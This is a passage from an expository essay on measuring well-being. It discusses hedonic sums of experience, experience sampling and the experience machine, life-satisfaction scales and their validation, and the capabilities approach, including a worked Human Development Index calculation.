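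But Joan's ratings may be only ordinal. Then we know that +6 feels better than +2, but not how many hours at +2 would be worth one hour at +6. Suppose v(6) = 10, v(2) = 2 and v(−1) = −1. Monday's total is now 2 × 10 − 3 = 17 and Tuesday's is still 10, so Monday is better, even though Joan's ratings haven't changed.

Somebody therefore has to supply v. In Adler's account of the theory, an observer does this by ranking whole stretches of experience. Adler points out that two observers can respect all of Joan's ratings and still disagree. Suppose she enjoys singing more than gardening, and gardening more than reading the paper. One observer thinks an hour of each is worth two hours of the next, which gives values of 4, 2 and 1. Another thinks an hour of each is worth three hours of the next, which gives 9, 3 and 1. The first observer prefers two hours of gardening and one of reading to an hour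 of singing, by 5 to 4. The second prefers the singing, by 9 to 7. Observers could likewise disagree about whether a country's total happiness had risen or fallen.

Joan could act as the observer of her own life, so that no stranger has to judge it. But she would still have to decide how many hours of gardening are worth an hour of singing, and that is a judgement about her feelings rather than something she feels during those hours. The total would depend on her experience without directly measuring it, unless feelings have a natural unit, as Edgeworth believed.

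### Recording how people feel

Economists used to object that feelings are private and cannot be measured. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the loudness of a noise is just as private, and psychologists have measured it for decades. People's reports of loudness, warmth and pain follow similar patterns as the stimulus gets stronger. Pleasure and pain also meet at a recognisable neutral point, much as hot and cold do. If you put each hand in a pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, eventually both hands will feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same even though the water differs, and they think this gives some basis for comparing people. Even if people share a zero point, one person's +6 may not be as far above it as another's.

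The psychologist's hourly prompts on a woman's phone are a form of experience sampling. The method's main advantage is that she doesn't have to remember anything. But it misses whatever happens between prompts, which can easily include short, intense moments. Each prompt also interrupts her. If one comes while she is practising with the choir, she may rate the singing and leave out her worry about tomorrow's scan, even though the worry is part of how she feels.

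The day reconstruction method is less intrusive. Respondents divide a recent day into episodes, such as the drive to work or lunch with a friend, and rate how they felt in each. This covers the whole day, but it again relies on memory, though only over a day or so, and a single rating for a two-hour lunch doesn't show how the respondent's feelings changed during it.

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues used the method with working women in Texas, who rated each episode from 0 to 6 on a list of feelings. The researchers averaged three ratings, including "happy" and "warm/friendly", into a positive-feeling score, and six others, such as "worried/anxious", into a negative-feeling score. Eating averaged 4.34 for positive feeling, exercise 4.31 and watching television 4.19. Adler calls such averages arbitrary by the standards of the theory, because no observer compared stretches of experience to establish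 how much each rating should count. Another index from the same research programme avoids the problem by counting an episode as 1 if it was unpleasant and 0 if it wasn't, but it treats an hour of mild irritation the same as an hour of agony.

A second difficulty for these methods is that people can feel good and bad at once. If Joan looks through photographs of her late mother, she may be both happy and sad, and it is unclear how to rate that hour on a scale from −10 to +10. Kahneman answered that such moments are rare because the brain systems behind good and bad feelings tend to inhibit each other. He added that the brain may compute a balance between them anyway. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) describes this balance as a running commentary on whether things are good or bad, and defines a person's objective happiness over a period as the average of her instant utility. Adler doubts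 that the balance captures everything that matters. An hour in which strong pleasure and strong pain cancel out would score the same as an hour of feeling nothing much, and many people would not consider the two equally good.

### How much of life the sum covers

Even a perfect record of Joan's Saturday can leave out much of how that day's concert affected her. She was nervous about it on Friday and still cheerful on Sunday, and a compliment from the conductor made her practise harder all winter. If we add up only the hours of the concert, we leave these effects out. We can include Friday and Sunday, but some effects will always fall beyond the end of any period shorter than her whole life. Edgeworth saw this when he wrote that the sum must run on into the infinite future.

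This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns the value of a stretch of experience and not of the event that caused it, but it does limit how people can use the result. A hospital that compares two versions of a painful test wants to know which is better for patients. The version with less total pain might still be worse if its last minute is so unpleasant that patients avoid the next test. To show that Joan was mistaken to choose one evening over another, we would need to know that the rest of her life would have gone equally well either way, which is rarely true of important choices.

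The problem is smaller when researchers compare groups and follow them for long enough. If a hospital randomly assigns patients to the two versions and samples their feelings for a year, it will catch most of the later effects without tracing each one to its cause. Researchers can't run such a trial on decisions like whether to have a child or leave a marriage. The sum of moments is therefore most useful for short, unpleasant episodes with few consequences and least useful for major life decisions.

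Kahneman and colleagues say that their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has made experience a relevant standard for judging outcomes, which they say is true of some human outcomes but not all. Bentham needed no such judgement, since he thought that pleasure and pain were the standard for everything. The 1997 theory shows how to add up feelings once we have decided that feelings are what matter, but it contains no argument for that decision.

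### The experience machine

The best-known argument against this view comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that could give you any experience. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you wouldn't know it was unreal. If only experience matters to well-being, a life in the machine with better experiences would be better for you than your own life. Most people who consider the offer turn it down, apparently because they don't think that life would be better, so something besides experience seems to matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* identifies the target as mental statism, the view that only a person's mental states affect her well-being. This includes hedonism, but the argument would apply equally to someone who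 valued interesting experiences over pleasant ones.

The weak step is inferring what people think is good for them from what they choose. Someone might refuse to plug in because her children need her, because she doesn't trust the machine, or because she dislikes giving up the life she has. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this last possibility by reversing the question. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. If contact with reality is what people care about, they should say yes. Many of De Brigard's respondents preferred to stay, and reality appealed to them less when it would be nothing like the life they knew.

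De Brigard, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), attributes such answers partly to status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, and partly to risk aversion. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also considers status quo bias the best explanation of why people refuse Nozick's offer. In later surveys he tried to remove the bias by cutting distracting details from the story, asking people to choose for a stranger, and making neither life the familiar one. Together these changes shifted the answers by 40 percentage points, but the last accounted for only 12 of them. Familiarity clearly affects the answers, but it seems to be one influence among several.

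Hedonists conclude that refusing the machine is weak evidence against their view, and this seems right. But the reversed question is no evidence for it. A person who stays in the simulation may do so because she is attached to the people she regards as her husband and friends, not because she cares only about how her life feels. Some philosophers also reply that trained judgement about thought experiments should count for more than the answers of people new to them, though training could equally teach people to give the answers their teachers expect.

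Comparing two lives avoids the problem of asking someone to give up a familiar life for another. Adler describes a scientist, David, who works hard and wants to make a discovery that his colleagues will respect. In one life he makes it, and in the other he only believes he has, because his colleagues pity him and pretend. David feels the same in both, yet the first life seems better for him. A hedonist can answer that it is hard to imagine the deception without also imagining the day David finds out. This may weaken the intuition, but many people still have it when they are told that he never will.

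### Experience as a standard for policy

A government can measure how people feel without first settling what well-being is. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explore whether economists could assess policies by measured experience instead of by what people say they would pay. They argue that people predict their own feelings badly, because they underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. If a council asks Joan what a quieter street would be worth to her, she thinks about the traffic, which she hardly notices while cooking or doing the accounts. Ratings of how she feels during the day would avoid that mistake.

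Hausman (2010) thinks economists should nevertheless keep to preference satisfaction. He finds the notion of happiness too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare too serious, and he particularly rejects the sum of momentary pleasures as a measure of welfare. His advice is easier to follow when people's preferences are well informed. If a preference rests on a bad forecast, an economist could correct the forecast and ask again. But to correct it, she would need to know how people in quieter streets actually feel, so even an economist who follows Hausman has a use for records of experience.

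Alexandrova (2005) objects that a person may learn some things about how her life is going only later. Suppose a woman enjoys a year of evenings with a man and then realises that he was manipulating her throughout. Her later distress will be recorded, but the evenings will keep their high scores, even though she would now say the year was bad. Alexandrova still thinks the measure suits some situations, but that deciding which ones takes ethical as well as psychological judgement.

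Adler's main objection is that feelings are at most one part of a good life. He compares two men, Cheery and Grumpy, whose health, income and social lives are much the same. Cheery is always in good spirits but knows little and forgets most of what happens to him. Grumpy's mood is flat or slightly low, but he notices everything around him, remembers his past in detail and has taught himself a great deal. Adler doesn't think Cheery clearly has the better life. Kahneman came to accept part of this objection. In a passage Adler quotes, Kahneman and a co-author withdrew his earlier view that people's evaluations of their lives were merely flawed indicators of how they felt, because people "care deeply about the narrative of their life".

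He still wanted governments to measure feelings separately and take them into account. Adler replies that this leaves governments with no way to weigh a gain in feeling against a loss of something else. Adler also doubts that an hour's feeling has a fixed value independent of the rest of the person's life. An observer might think an hour of contentment adds more to a life that is otherwise going well than to one built on a deception.

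Layard believes that aiming at happiness protects people from officials who think they know best, but Adler argues that it does the reverse. If treating depression raises happiness more than treating bad knees, a government that pursues happiness has a reason to steer people towards treatment for depression, even when they would rather have their knees fixed. The toaster example weakens the argument that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them. Still, Kahneman and colleagues don't recommend overruling anyone. They think the value of freedom and the danger that officials will abuse their power are sounder reasons for restraint.

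Adler would treat happiness as one of the things people have preferences over, and use surveys or observed choices to find out how much of other things they would give up for it. Governments could then weigh happiness against health or income as people themselves do. This works well when people know what their options feel like. The man with amnesia doesn't remember the shocks, so he would pay nothing to replace the toaster on the left and would be shocked again the next morning.

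## The view that each person's own judgement of their life is the standard

Adler would have governments weigh happiness against health and income, but others would leave the weighing to each person by asking her how satisfied she is with her life. When Joan answers 7, she has already weighed her bad back against the choir, her free day and whatever else matters to her. On this view, her 7 has meaning because it is her own judgement of her life.

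A person's judgement of their own life can take account of things that other measures miss. Joan's choices between jobs don't reflect her back pain, since nobody has ever offered her a life without it. Her hourly ratings would record how much she enjoys a rehearsal, but not how much she cares about singing well. On this view, Adler's Grumpy, whose mood is flat but who has taught himself a great deal, can also rate his life above Cheery's. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, a 2025 draft essay, draws a similar contrast between researchers who count good and bad feelings, and so rely on a hedonist idea of well-being, and people who rate their own lives by their own criteria. If Joan is a hedonist, she can still rate her life by how pleasant it is.

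Some supporters claim only that people are well placed to judge how their lives are going, which a hedonist could accept. Others think a favourable judgement is what makes a life go well for the person living it. This second claim is a theory of well-being, and its supporters have to account for judgements that rest on mistakes.

### The questions

Researchers most often measure life satisfaction with a single question, according to *General Life Satisfaction Short Scale (L-1)*. A common version is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The textbook chapter *What subjective wellbeing is and why it matters* uses a scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (very satisfied).

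The Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, is a survey question that doesn't mention satisfaction. Respondents imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them on rung 10 and the worst possible life on rung 0, then say which rung they are on.

The psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues published the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7. One is "I am satisfied with my life". The others are that their life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they have got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it again. The last two prompt people to look back over many years, unlike a question about life "nowadays".

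### Authentic happiness

The philosopher L. W. Sumner developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He argues that a person is well off to the extent that she is authentically happy. She is happy, in his sense, if she finds her life fulfilling and judges that it meets her own standards. Her happiness is authentic if it is informed and really her own.

Adler describes a scientist, David, who is satisfied with his life and whose colleagues let him believe falsely that he has made a discovery. If learning the truth would change David's judgement of his life, as it probably would, Sumner wouldn't accept his satisfaction as a measure of his welfare. If David wouldn't mind because he had enjoyed the work anyway, the deception doesn't matter. David's own priorities therefore determine which facts he needs to know, and Sumner doesn't have to imagine an ideally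 informed David. Under Sumner's theory, the recovery of a stranger Parfit has forgotten also doesn't make Parfit's life better, because he never hears of it and so it can't affect how he judges his life.

The requirement that the verdict be the person's own is harder to apply. Suppose a woman's family taught her from childhood that a wife's wishes don't count, and she rates her life 8. Sumner would doubt the 8, because she has had no real chance to question the standard behind it. But upbringing shapes everyone's standards, and Joan may love choirs only because her school had one. An official who wanted to discount the woman's answer would have to decide that her upbringing was worse than Joan's in the relevant way. Asking people to rate their own lives was attractive largely because officials wouldn't have to make such decisions.

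Survey researchers don't check whether respondents know the relevant facts or were free to form their own standards. A score of 7 is therefore at best evidence of the judgement Sumner cares about, the one the person would give if both conditions were met.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron doubts that many people have a settled judgement of their lives to report. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), he argues that people seldom assess their lives as a whole, and that when they do, they can reasonably do so from several standpoints. Joan could compare her life with what she hoped for at thirty, with last year, or with the life of a friend who has cancer, and she might give a different rating each time even though her life hadn't changed. She may also decide to be satisfied because she thinks people ought to be grateful for what they have. A dying man can sincerely say that he is satisfied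 with his life without thinking that it is going well.

Two experiments from around 1990 seemed to support this worry. People rated their satisfaction higher if they had just found a dime, or if a disabled person was in the room. But Lange and Grünbaum (2023) note in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* that most such effects were small or absent in some later replications. It therefore seems unlikely that people's answers depend mainly on trivial events, though they could still be answering out of habit.

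### What people think of when they choose a number

Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, interviewed 100 residents of the United Kingdom for 30 to 60 minutes each to find out how people answer life satisfaction questions. The interviewers asked each person either a 0 to 10 satisfaction question or the Cantril ladder question, had them think aloud, and then questioned them about their reasoning. They recruited people through personal networks, social media and word of mouth, and wanted variety more than a representative sample, so the percentages describe only the people interviewed.

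Most participants thought only about their own circumstances, though some included a partner or close family. They gave mostly coherent reasons, including health, work, money, home and relationships. This fits earlier work in which people thought aloud. Lea (2014) sorted what people mentioned into thirteen categories, and *Bringing life to mind* (2018) found some support for the idea that people use certain information consistently.

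The participants judged different periods of their lives. In the interviews, 38% considered their life at present, 17% the past few years and 12% their whole life, while the rest chose periods from a few days to a few decades. Older people were more likely to judge their whole life. Some of them said they would give a lower number for the present alone, typically because their health was getting worse or their friends were dying. If a seventy-year-old gives her whole life an 8 but would rate the present lower, a council that takes the 8 as a rating of her life now will overestimate how well she is doing.

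Some participants consulted their feelings to rate their lives. One, who gave a 9, said money was tight but work was enjoyable, the relationship was happy and "things are good". Others reasoned their way to a number. A man of about thirty gave his life a 5 although he earned more than the average salary, because he had moved back in with his parents and had too little time for hiking. Few thought their current mood or the events of the past few days had affected their answer. Two people had postponed their interviews because a close relative had gone into hospital, and less than a week later both said this hadn't influenced their number. People aren't always good at knowing what has influenced them, so these reports are weaker evidence than the replications.

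One man with 1,800 science fiction paperbacks took the ladder's phrase "best possible life" to include every world a science fiction author had ever invented. Most people had more modest ideas of what was possible.

Haybron's worry seems right about some of these people. One participant began to think during the conversation that the right answer might be 8, and explained that nobody had ever asked for such a number. Another thought 7 was perhaps just "a nice round number". But Fabian and colleagues also found that people's rankings of possible lives were fairly stable, and that those with better lives tended to give higher numbers. Many people may have a settled view that their life is going fairly well, but not that it is a 7. The later version of the study, *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, also supports earlier validations of the scales while reporting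 systematic differences in how people use them.

Participants answered the opening question easily, but many disliked having their lives analysed through a number, and one called it "an alien thing". Fabian and colleagues therefore reject the claim that life satisfaction scales are democratic, because people who could tell policymakers directly how they were doing wouldn't use a single number. Fabian and colleagues argue that researchers should treat what people say in their own words as the basic data. This is awkward for anyone who takes people's own judgement as the standard, because some people judge that a number can't express how their life is going. But a government that has to compare thousands of lives will find it hard to do so from conversations alone.

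### How psychologists test a score

Psychologists can't compare Joan's 7 directly with her satisfaction, so they use construct validation, which means checking whether scores follow the patterns expected if they measure what researchers intend. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes the usual procedure. Researchers define what they want to measure, write the questions, and then test the answers for those patterns.

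People's answers to the five statements on the Satisfaction With Life Scale tend to rise and fall together. A single underlying factor accounted for 66% of the variation in their answers, which Diener's team took as a sign that the statements measure one thing. People also gave similar answers when they took the test again two months later. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), which people picking numbers at random wouldn't produce.

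Researchers also compare scores with what other people observe. In one early study, interviewers rated 53 elderly people in Illinois on how active they were and how much they directed their own learning. These ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the scale, which Alexandrova and Haybron say is adequate by the standards of the field. At that level, each measure accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Friends and relatives asked how satisfied someone is also tend to agree moderately with the person's own answer. A friend doesn't share Joan's habits with numbers, so agreement suggests that both are responding to something real about her life, though it is weaker evidence if the friend is only repeating what Joan has told her.

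The economists Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether ratings predict what people do. They used about 700,000 observations from annual surveys of the same people, covering 34 years in Germany, 25 in the United Kingdom and 20 in Australia. People rated their satisfaction with their job, home, partner and health, from 1 to 7 in the United Kingdom and from 0 to 10 elsewhere. Kaiser and Oswald then checked whether each person changed jobs, moved house, separated or went into hospital the following year. In a typical year about 10% changed jobs and between 1% and 2% separated.

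Kaiser and Oswald compared two ways of predicting each event, one using the person's rating and the other using a long list of facts such as income, education, marital status and number of children. Both also allowed for age, the year of the survey and each person's usual tendency to leave. The rating predicted better in nine of the twelve comparisons. For British jobs, the equation with the rating accounted for 4.4% of the variation in who left, against 2.0% for the one with the facts. Most of the margins were much smaller, such as 9.1% against 8.9% for moving house in Germany. For moving house in Australia, the facts did better, by 22.0% to 19.5%. Kaiser and Oswald admit that nine out of twelve is not decisive, but it is striking that a single rating did about as well as the list of facts.

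The chance of leaving also fell steadily as the rating rose. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports that people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. When Kaiser and Oswald compared people with themselves in other years and allowed for changes in their circumstances, people were still more likely to leave after a year in which their rating was below their own average. The pattern therefore can't be explained by some people always being both gloomy and restless.

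The relationship was also close to a straight line, which Kaiser and Oswald take as a sign that people have some reliable inner scale, although nobody knows how they use it. But a straight line shows that the steps on the scale are equal only if the chance of leaving also falls in equal steps as felt satisfaction rises, and nobody can observe that directly. Going into hospital isn't always the patient's decision, and people dissatisfied with their health may simply know they are ill.

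These were ratings of particular parts of life. Deciding whether you like your job is easier than deciding how your whole life is going, so the results don't answer Haybron. They also don't show what the ratings are about. Joan might leave a job she rates 3 because it makes her miserable, because she wants a different one, or because she thinks her life would be better without it.

### What the tests leave out

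Alexandrova and Haybron approve of construct validation in theory. Scientists developed the concept of temperature alongside the instruments for measuring it, using each to correct the other, and psychologists could do the same with well-being. But they complain that in practice researchers rely on statistics and ignore what philosophers have learned about well-being.

Nearly everything correlates with well-being to some extent, and people can reconcile almost any result with common sense. If a measure rises with income, they say that money helps, and if it doesn't, they say that money can't buy happiness. Alexandrova and Haybron imagine two measures that both correlate with money, health and relationships, one more closely with money and the other more closely with relationships. Both could pass the usual tests even if only one were right.

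Some researchers prefer measures of life satisfaction to measures of mood because life satisfaction is more closely related to income, freedom and good government. But a study of a global survey found that mood was more closely related than life satisfaction was to whether people had friends to count on, and to whether they had learned something new and been treated with respect the day before. Those seem at least as important to a good life. And if hedonism is true, a weak relationship between mood and income may just show that income does little for well-being. Researchers can't choose between the measures without asking what well-being is.

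A psychologist can reply that she never claimed to measure well-being itself. Lange and Grünbaum distinguish theories of what well-being is from theories of how its markers, such as health and good moods, relate to one another. The psychologist can study how satisfaction varies with income without deciding whether satisfaction is well-being itself or only a sign of it. This is a fair defence of her research, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know whether satisfaction is worth raising.

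Alexandrova herself gives a bolder reply. As Lange and Grünbaum read her 2017 book, she argues that if a scale has repeatedly passed these tests, we have reason to be confident that it measures well-being, or at least a central part of it. The reasoning is like trusting witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lange and Grünbaum answer that this will persuade only people who already accept that survey findings can change our view of what well-being is. For those who think that what is good for a person is a question for moral philosophy, agreement between the measures shows only that they measure the same thing.

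Sumner gives a philosophical argument for caring about satisfaction, but the usual tests of satisfaction don't check whether it is authentic. David would pass them. His yearly ratings of his life would be steady, his friends outside the laboratory would agree that he was satisfied, and he wouldn't leave his job.

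## The view that well-being includes goods that are not felt

An objective list theorist can say that David's life is going worse than his satisfied answers suggest, because achievement is good for him and he has achieved less than he thinks. On this view, an accurate measure of his welfare would be lower than his own rating, and the difference wouldn't count against the measure.

Researchers who take this view can still ask people questions. *Determinants of Well-Being* points out that writers use "subjective" and "objective" inconsistently, sometimes for what well-being consists of and sometimes for how someone assesses it. If Joan says her sister would look after her in an illness, her report is subjective, but it is evidence of a close relationship, which is on most objective lists.

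### Contentment among the deprived

Sen made the best-known argument for counting more than feelings. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he describes a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so it is hard to believe they were so much healthier. Sen thought they had come to accept their condition.

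Philosophers use the term adaptive preferences for wants and standards that people have lowered to fit bad circumstances. Jon Elster, who did much to popularise the idea, compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People who have been deprived for a long time, with little hope of change, often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small things.
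2. They may therefore be as contented as people who are much healthier, better fed and freer.
3. If well-being were only contentment, or only getting what one wants, the two groups would be equally well off.
4. They aren't equally well off, because hunger, illness and subjection are bad for people who have got used to them.
5. So well-being isn't only contentment or getting what one wants.

A hedonist can accept the first two steps and still think the widows were badly off. Illness hurts and shortens lives, and a widow who made the best of things would probably have been much happier with a doctor and enough to eat. To refute hedonism, Sen needs an example of a deprived woman who is as happy over her whole life as a healthy, free one. Many people would still say the free woman has the better life, but they would be relying on the same kind of intuition as in David's case.

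The survey doesn't show how the widows felt, either. They may have been comparing themselves with other widows, or may have thought it wasn't their place to complain. The survey is strong evidence that a government shouldn't distribute doctors according to how many people say they are ill, but much weaker evidence that someone can feel fine throughout her life and still be badly off.

### What people are able to do and be

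Sen proposed that we look at what people manage to do and be, such as being well nourished, getting around or taking part in the life of a village. He called these functionings. A person's capability is the range of functionings open to her, including those she doesn't choose. A man who fasts for religious reasons may be as undernourished as a man who has no food, but the man who fasts has the option to eat.

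Sen had reasons for not simply counting people's possessions. A bicycle gets Colin to work but is no use to someone who can't ride, and a pregnant woman needs more food than other women to be equally well nourished. In Sen's notation, x stands for a person's goods, c(x) for their useful properties, and f for the way she uses them. Her functionings are then

b = f(c(x)).

Sen described a person's happiness as one function, h(b), of the way she lives, b, and the value of living that way as another, v(b). He thought hedonists were mistaken to treat h as if it were v. A person's capability is the set of every b she could reach, given the goods she could obtain and the ways she could use them.

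The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further and drew up a list. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she names ten central capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault
- using one's senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, or planning one's own life
- affiliation with others, on terms of respect
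- living with concern for animals and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

She holds that a decent society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each of them, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another.

Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but didn't think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. After a government programme told them about their rights and how other people lived, they became much more discontented and began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. If officials had judged the programme by satisfaction scores, they might have stopped it.

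In *Who Is the Happy Warrior?* (2008), Nussbaum criticises happiness surveys more generally. She objects that asking for a single rating makes people combine parts of their lives that may have no common measure. A respondent can't reply that her work is going well but her friend is dying. She also thinks that questions about satisfaction confuse a feeling with a judgement. John Stuart Mill is supposed to have said on his deathbed that he had done his work, and he could judge his life favourably without enjoying that moment. She also doubts that good feelings are always good for people or bad ones always bad. Someone may, like David, be cheerful only because he has been deceived, and grief for a dead child is painful but appropriate. This last objection applies mainly to measures of feeling, since people can allow for such things when they rate their lives.

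### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) describes human development as "a process of enlarging people's choices", which is close to Sen's idea of capability. Its Human Development Index (HDI) gives each country a number from 0 to 1. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2020 technical notes* (2020) define that number as the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three indices, for health, education and income.

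Suppose that in Orvia, an invented country, life expectancy is 72 years. Adults have had 9 years of schooling on average, a child starting school can expect 14.4, and yearly income per head is $10,000. To put these figures on a common scale, the statisticians fix a lowest and a highest value for each. The article *Human Development Index* gives 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, $100 and $75,000 for income, and maximums of 15 and 18 for the two schooling figures. The calculation is:

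Health: (72 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.80

Education: ½ × (9/15 + 14.4/18) = 0.70

Income: (ln 10,000 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) ≈ 0.696

HDI = (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.696)^(1/3) ≈ 0.73

The logarithms make an extra dollar count for less as a country gets richer. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Costa Rica has a life expectancy of 80.8 years, 8.8 mean and 16.3 expected years of schooling, and an income of $23,417 per person. The same steps applied to these rounded figures give an HDI of 0.832, and the official value is 0.833.

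Until 2010 the UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three indices, but it now takes the geometric mean. A country with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would score 0.70 under the old method and 0.62 under the new one, so a high income now makes up less for bad schools.

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, who started the UNDP's reports in 1990, wanted a single number that could compete with national income. Sen, who advised him, at first thought a single number too crude. Haq's team assumed the three dimensions matter equally and gave them equal weight, without asking the people of each country whether they agreed.

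Equal weights set a rate of exchange between years of life and money. One more year of life expectancy raises Orvia's score as much as an extra $926 of yearly income per head would, which is 9% of its income. If Orvia's income were $1,000 and nothing else were different, the figure would be $45, or 4.5%. At $50,000 it would be about $6,350, or 13%. An extra year of life therefore counts for less in the poorer country, even relative to income. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the index on these grounds in 2010. People in the poorer Orvia would probably not agree to such a rate.

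The HDI is also a rough measure of capability. It records how long people live and how long they spend in school, but not what else they could have done, and the income it counts is only a means. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2025) notes that it also omits inequality, sustainability and subjective well-being. According to Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026), India's score rose from 0.699 in 2024 to 0.700 in 2025, moving the country from the medium category to the high one. The UNDP's inequality-adjusted score for India was 0.490.

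Governments nevertheless set targets with the Human Development Index (HDI). Zoundi, who works in the UNDP office that produces the HDI reports, notes that Brunei aims to rank among the top ten countries by 2035. Brunei's income per head is already above $75,000, where the income index stops rising, so it can improve its score only through longer lives or more schooling. It could increase schooling by teaching people more, or by keeping them enrolled for longer whether or not they learn anything.

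### Who chooses the goods and their weights

Nussbaum relies on philosophical argument about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and looks for answers that people of different religions and traditions could accept for political purposes. This lets her say that the women in Andhra Pradesh were deprived before they thought so themselves. But a philosopher's sense of what dignity requires comes partly from her own life. Nussbaum replies that she revised her list after discussions with people in other countries, particularly women in India, and that each country should decide democratically what the items mean in practice.

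Sen refused to endorse a fixed list of capabilities because he thought people should choose and weigh them through public discussion, according to their purpose. In the 2000s, the British researchers Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard combined the two methods by drawing up a list from human rights treaties, then holding discussions with members of the public and with groups at particular risk of discrimination. Discussion brings in experience that experts lack, such as what it is like to depend on a carer. But a widow who wouldn't complain to a survey interviewer may be even less willing to speak up in front of her brothers-in-law.

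A third method is to ask many people privately what they would choose. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, describe the weights in the HDI as ad hoc and propose taking weights from people's preferences. They treat a small change in a person's well-being as a weighted sum of changes in its aspects:

Δu ≈ Σ (∂u/∂wⱼ) · Δwⱼ,

where wⱼ is the level of an aspect such as health, and ∂u/∂wⱼ is how much a little more of it adds to her utility. The sum is reliable only for small changes, because the weights may shift as her life does.

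They collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics and added some of their own. In December 2011 they recruited Americans online and gave each of them 30 imaginary choices. A respondent might have to choose between somewhat better health and a somewhat stronger sense of purpose, either one lasting for the next four years. The options differed in two, three, four or six aspects, which a computer picked at random. The main analysis covers 4,608 people and leaves out those who finished in under eight minutes.

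In choices about their own lives, people gave the most weight to the overall well-being of themselves and their families. Its coefficient was 0.46, meaning that moving this aspect from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other shifted the average answer by 46% of the scale. The coefficient was 0.43 for their family's happiness, 0.42 for health, 0.40 for being a good, moral person, 0.34 for financial security, and 0.32 for having options and the freedom to choose among them. Satisfaction with life ranked 11th out of 108 aspects, at 0.31, and "how happy you feel" ranked 39th.

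When respondents voted on imaginary national policies, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power scored highest, at 0.39. People's freedom to choose among many options scored 0.35, and life satisfaction only 0.18. Benjamin and colleagues take this as evidence that people value capabilities as Sen understood them.

These respondents said they cared about more than feelings. Power over others and social status scored close to zero or below, and the researchers suspect that people reported the preferences they would like to have. The highest-scoring item means almost the same thing as what the index is supposed to measure. People can also care about something without thinking that it benefits them, as Joan does when she gives up the choir to drive her sister to hospital, and they may often care about being a good, moral person in this way.

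The main estimates also treat all respondents as having the same preferences, which the researchers say a government shouldn't do. Men and women gave similar weights in choices about their own lives, with a correlation of 0.91. But the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' weights was only 0.60 when they voted on policy. Liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first among the policy aspects, and conservatives ranked it 113th.

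Researchers can also ask such questions of the people a policy is meant to serve. In Flanders, *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions* derived weights for those dimensions from older people's ratings of hypothetical lives. Raising income from €1,500 to €2,700 added 1.09 points to the rating on an 11-point scale, and raising it further added little. Reducing health problems from moderately severe to non-severe raised ratings much more than eliminating non-severe problems.

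Surveys like these let people set the weights without having to speak at a meeting. But someone who has learned to expect poor health may also be willing to give up little to improve it, so Sen's difficulty can affect the weights too. If the Calcutta widows had set the weights, the index might have given their illnesses very little importance.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose a hermit has no interest in company. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as good for everyone has to say that friends would make the hermit's life better, even if he found them a nuisance. The philosopher Peter Railton thought that a theory of this kind gives "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". He argued that whatever is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware.

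One reply is that indifference can be a misfortune. A woman with severe depression may feel nothing when her children visit, but we don't conclude that she has no reason to want to be close to them. This example partly supports Railton, though, since she would presumably care about them if she recovered, whereas the hermit isn't ill and may never change his mind.

Another reply is that the hermit benefits from being able to have friends, whether or not he makes any. This is plausible for most people, because they change their minds, and an official can't tell in advance who won't. But if the hermit would never want company, it is harder to see how the option benefits him.

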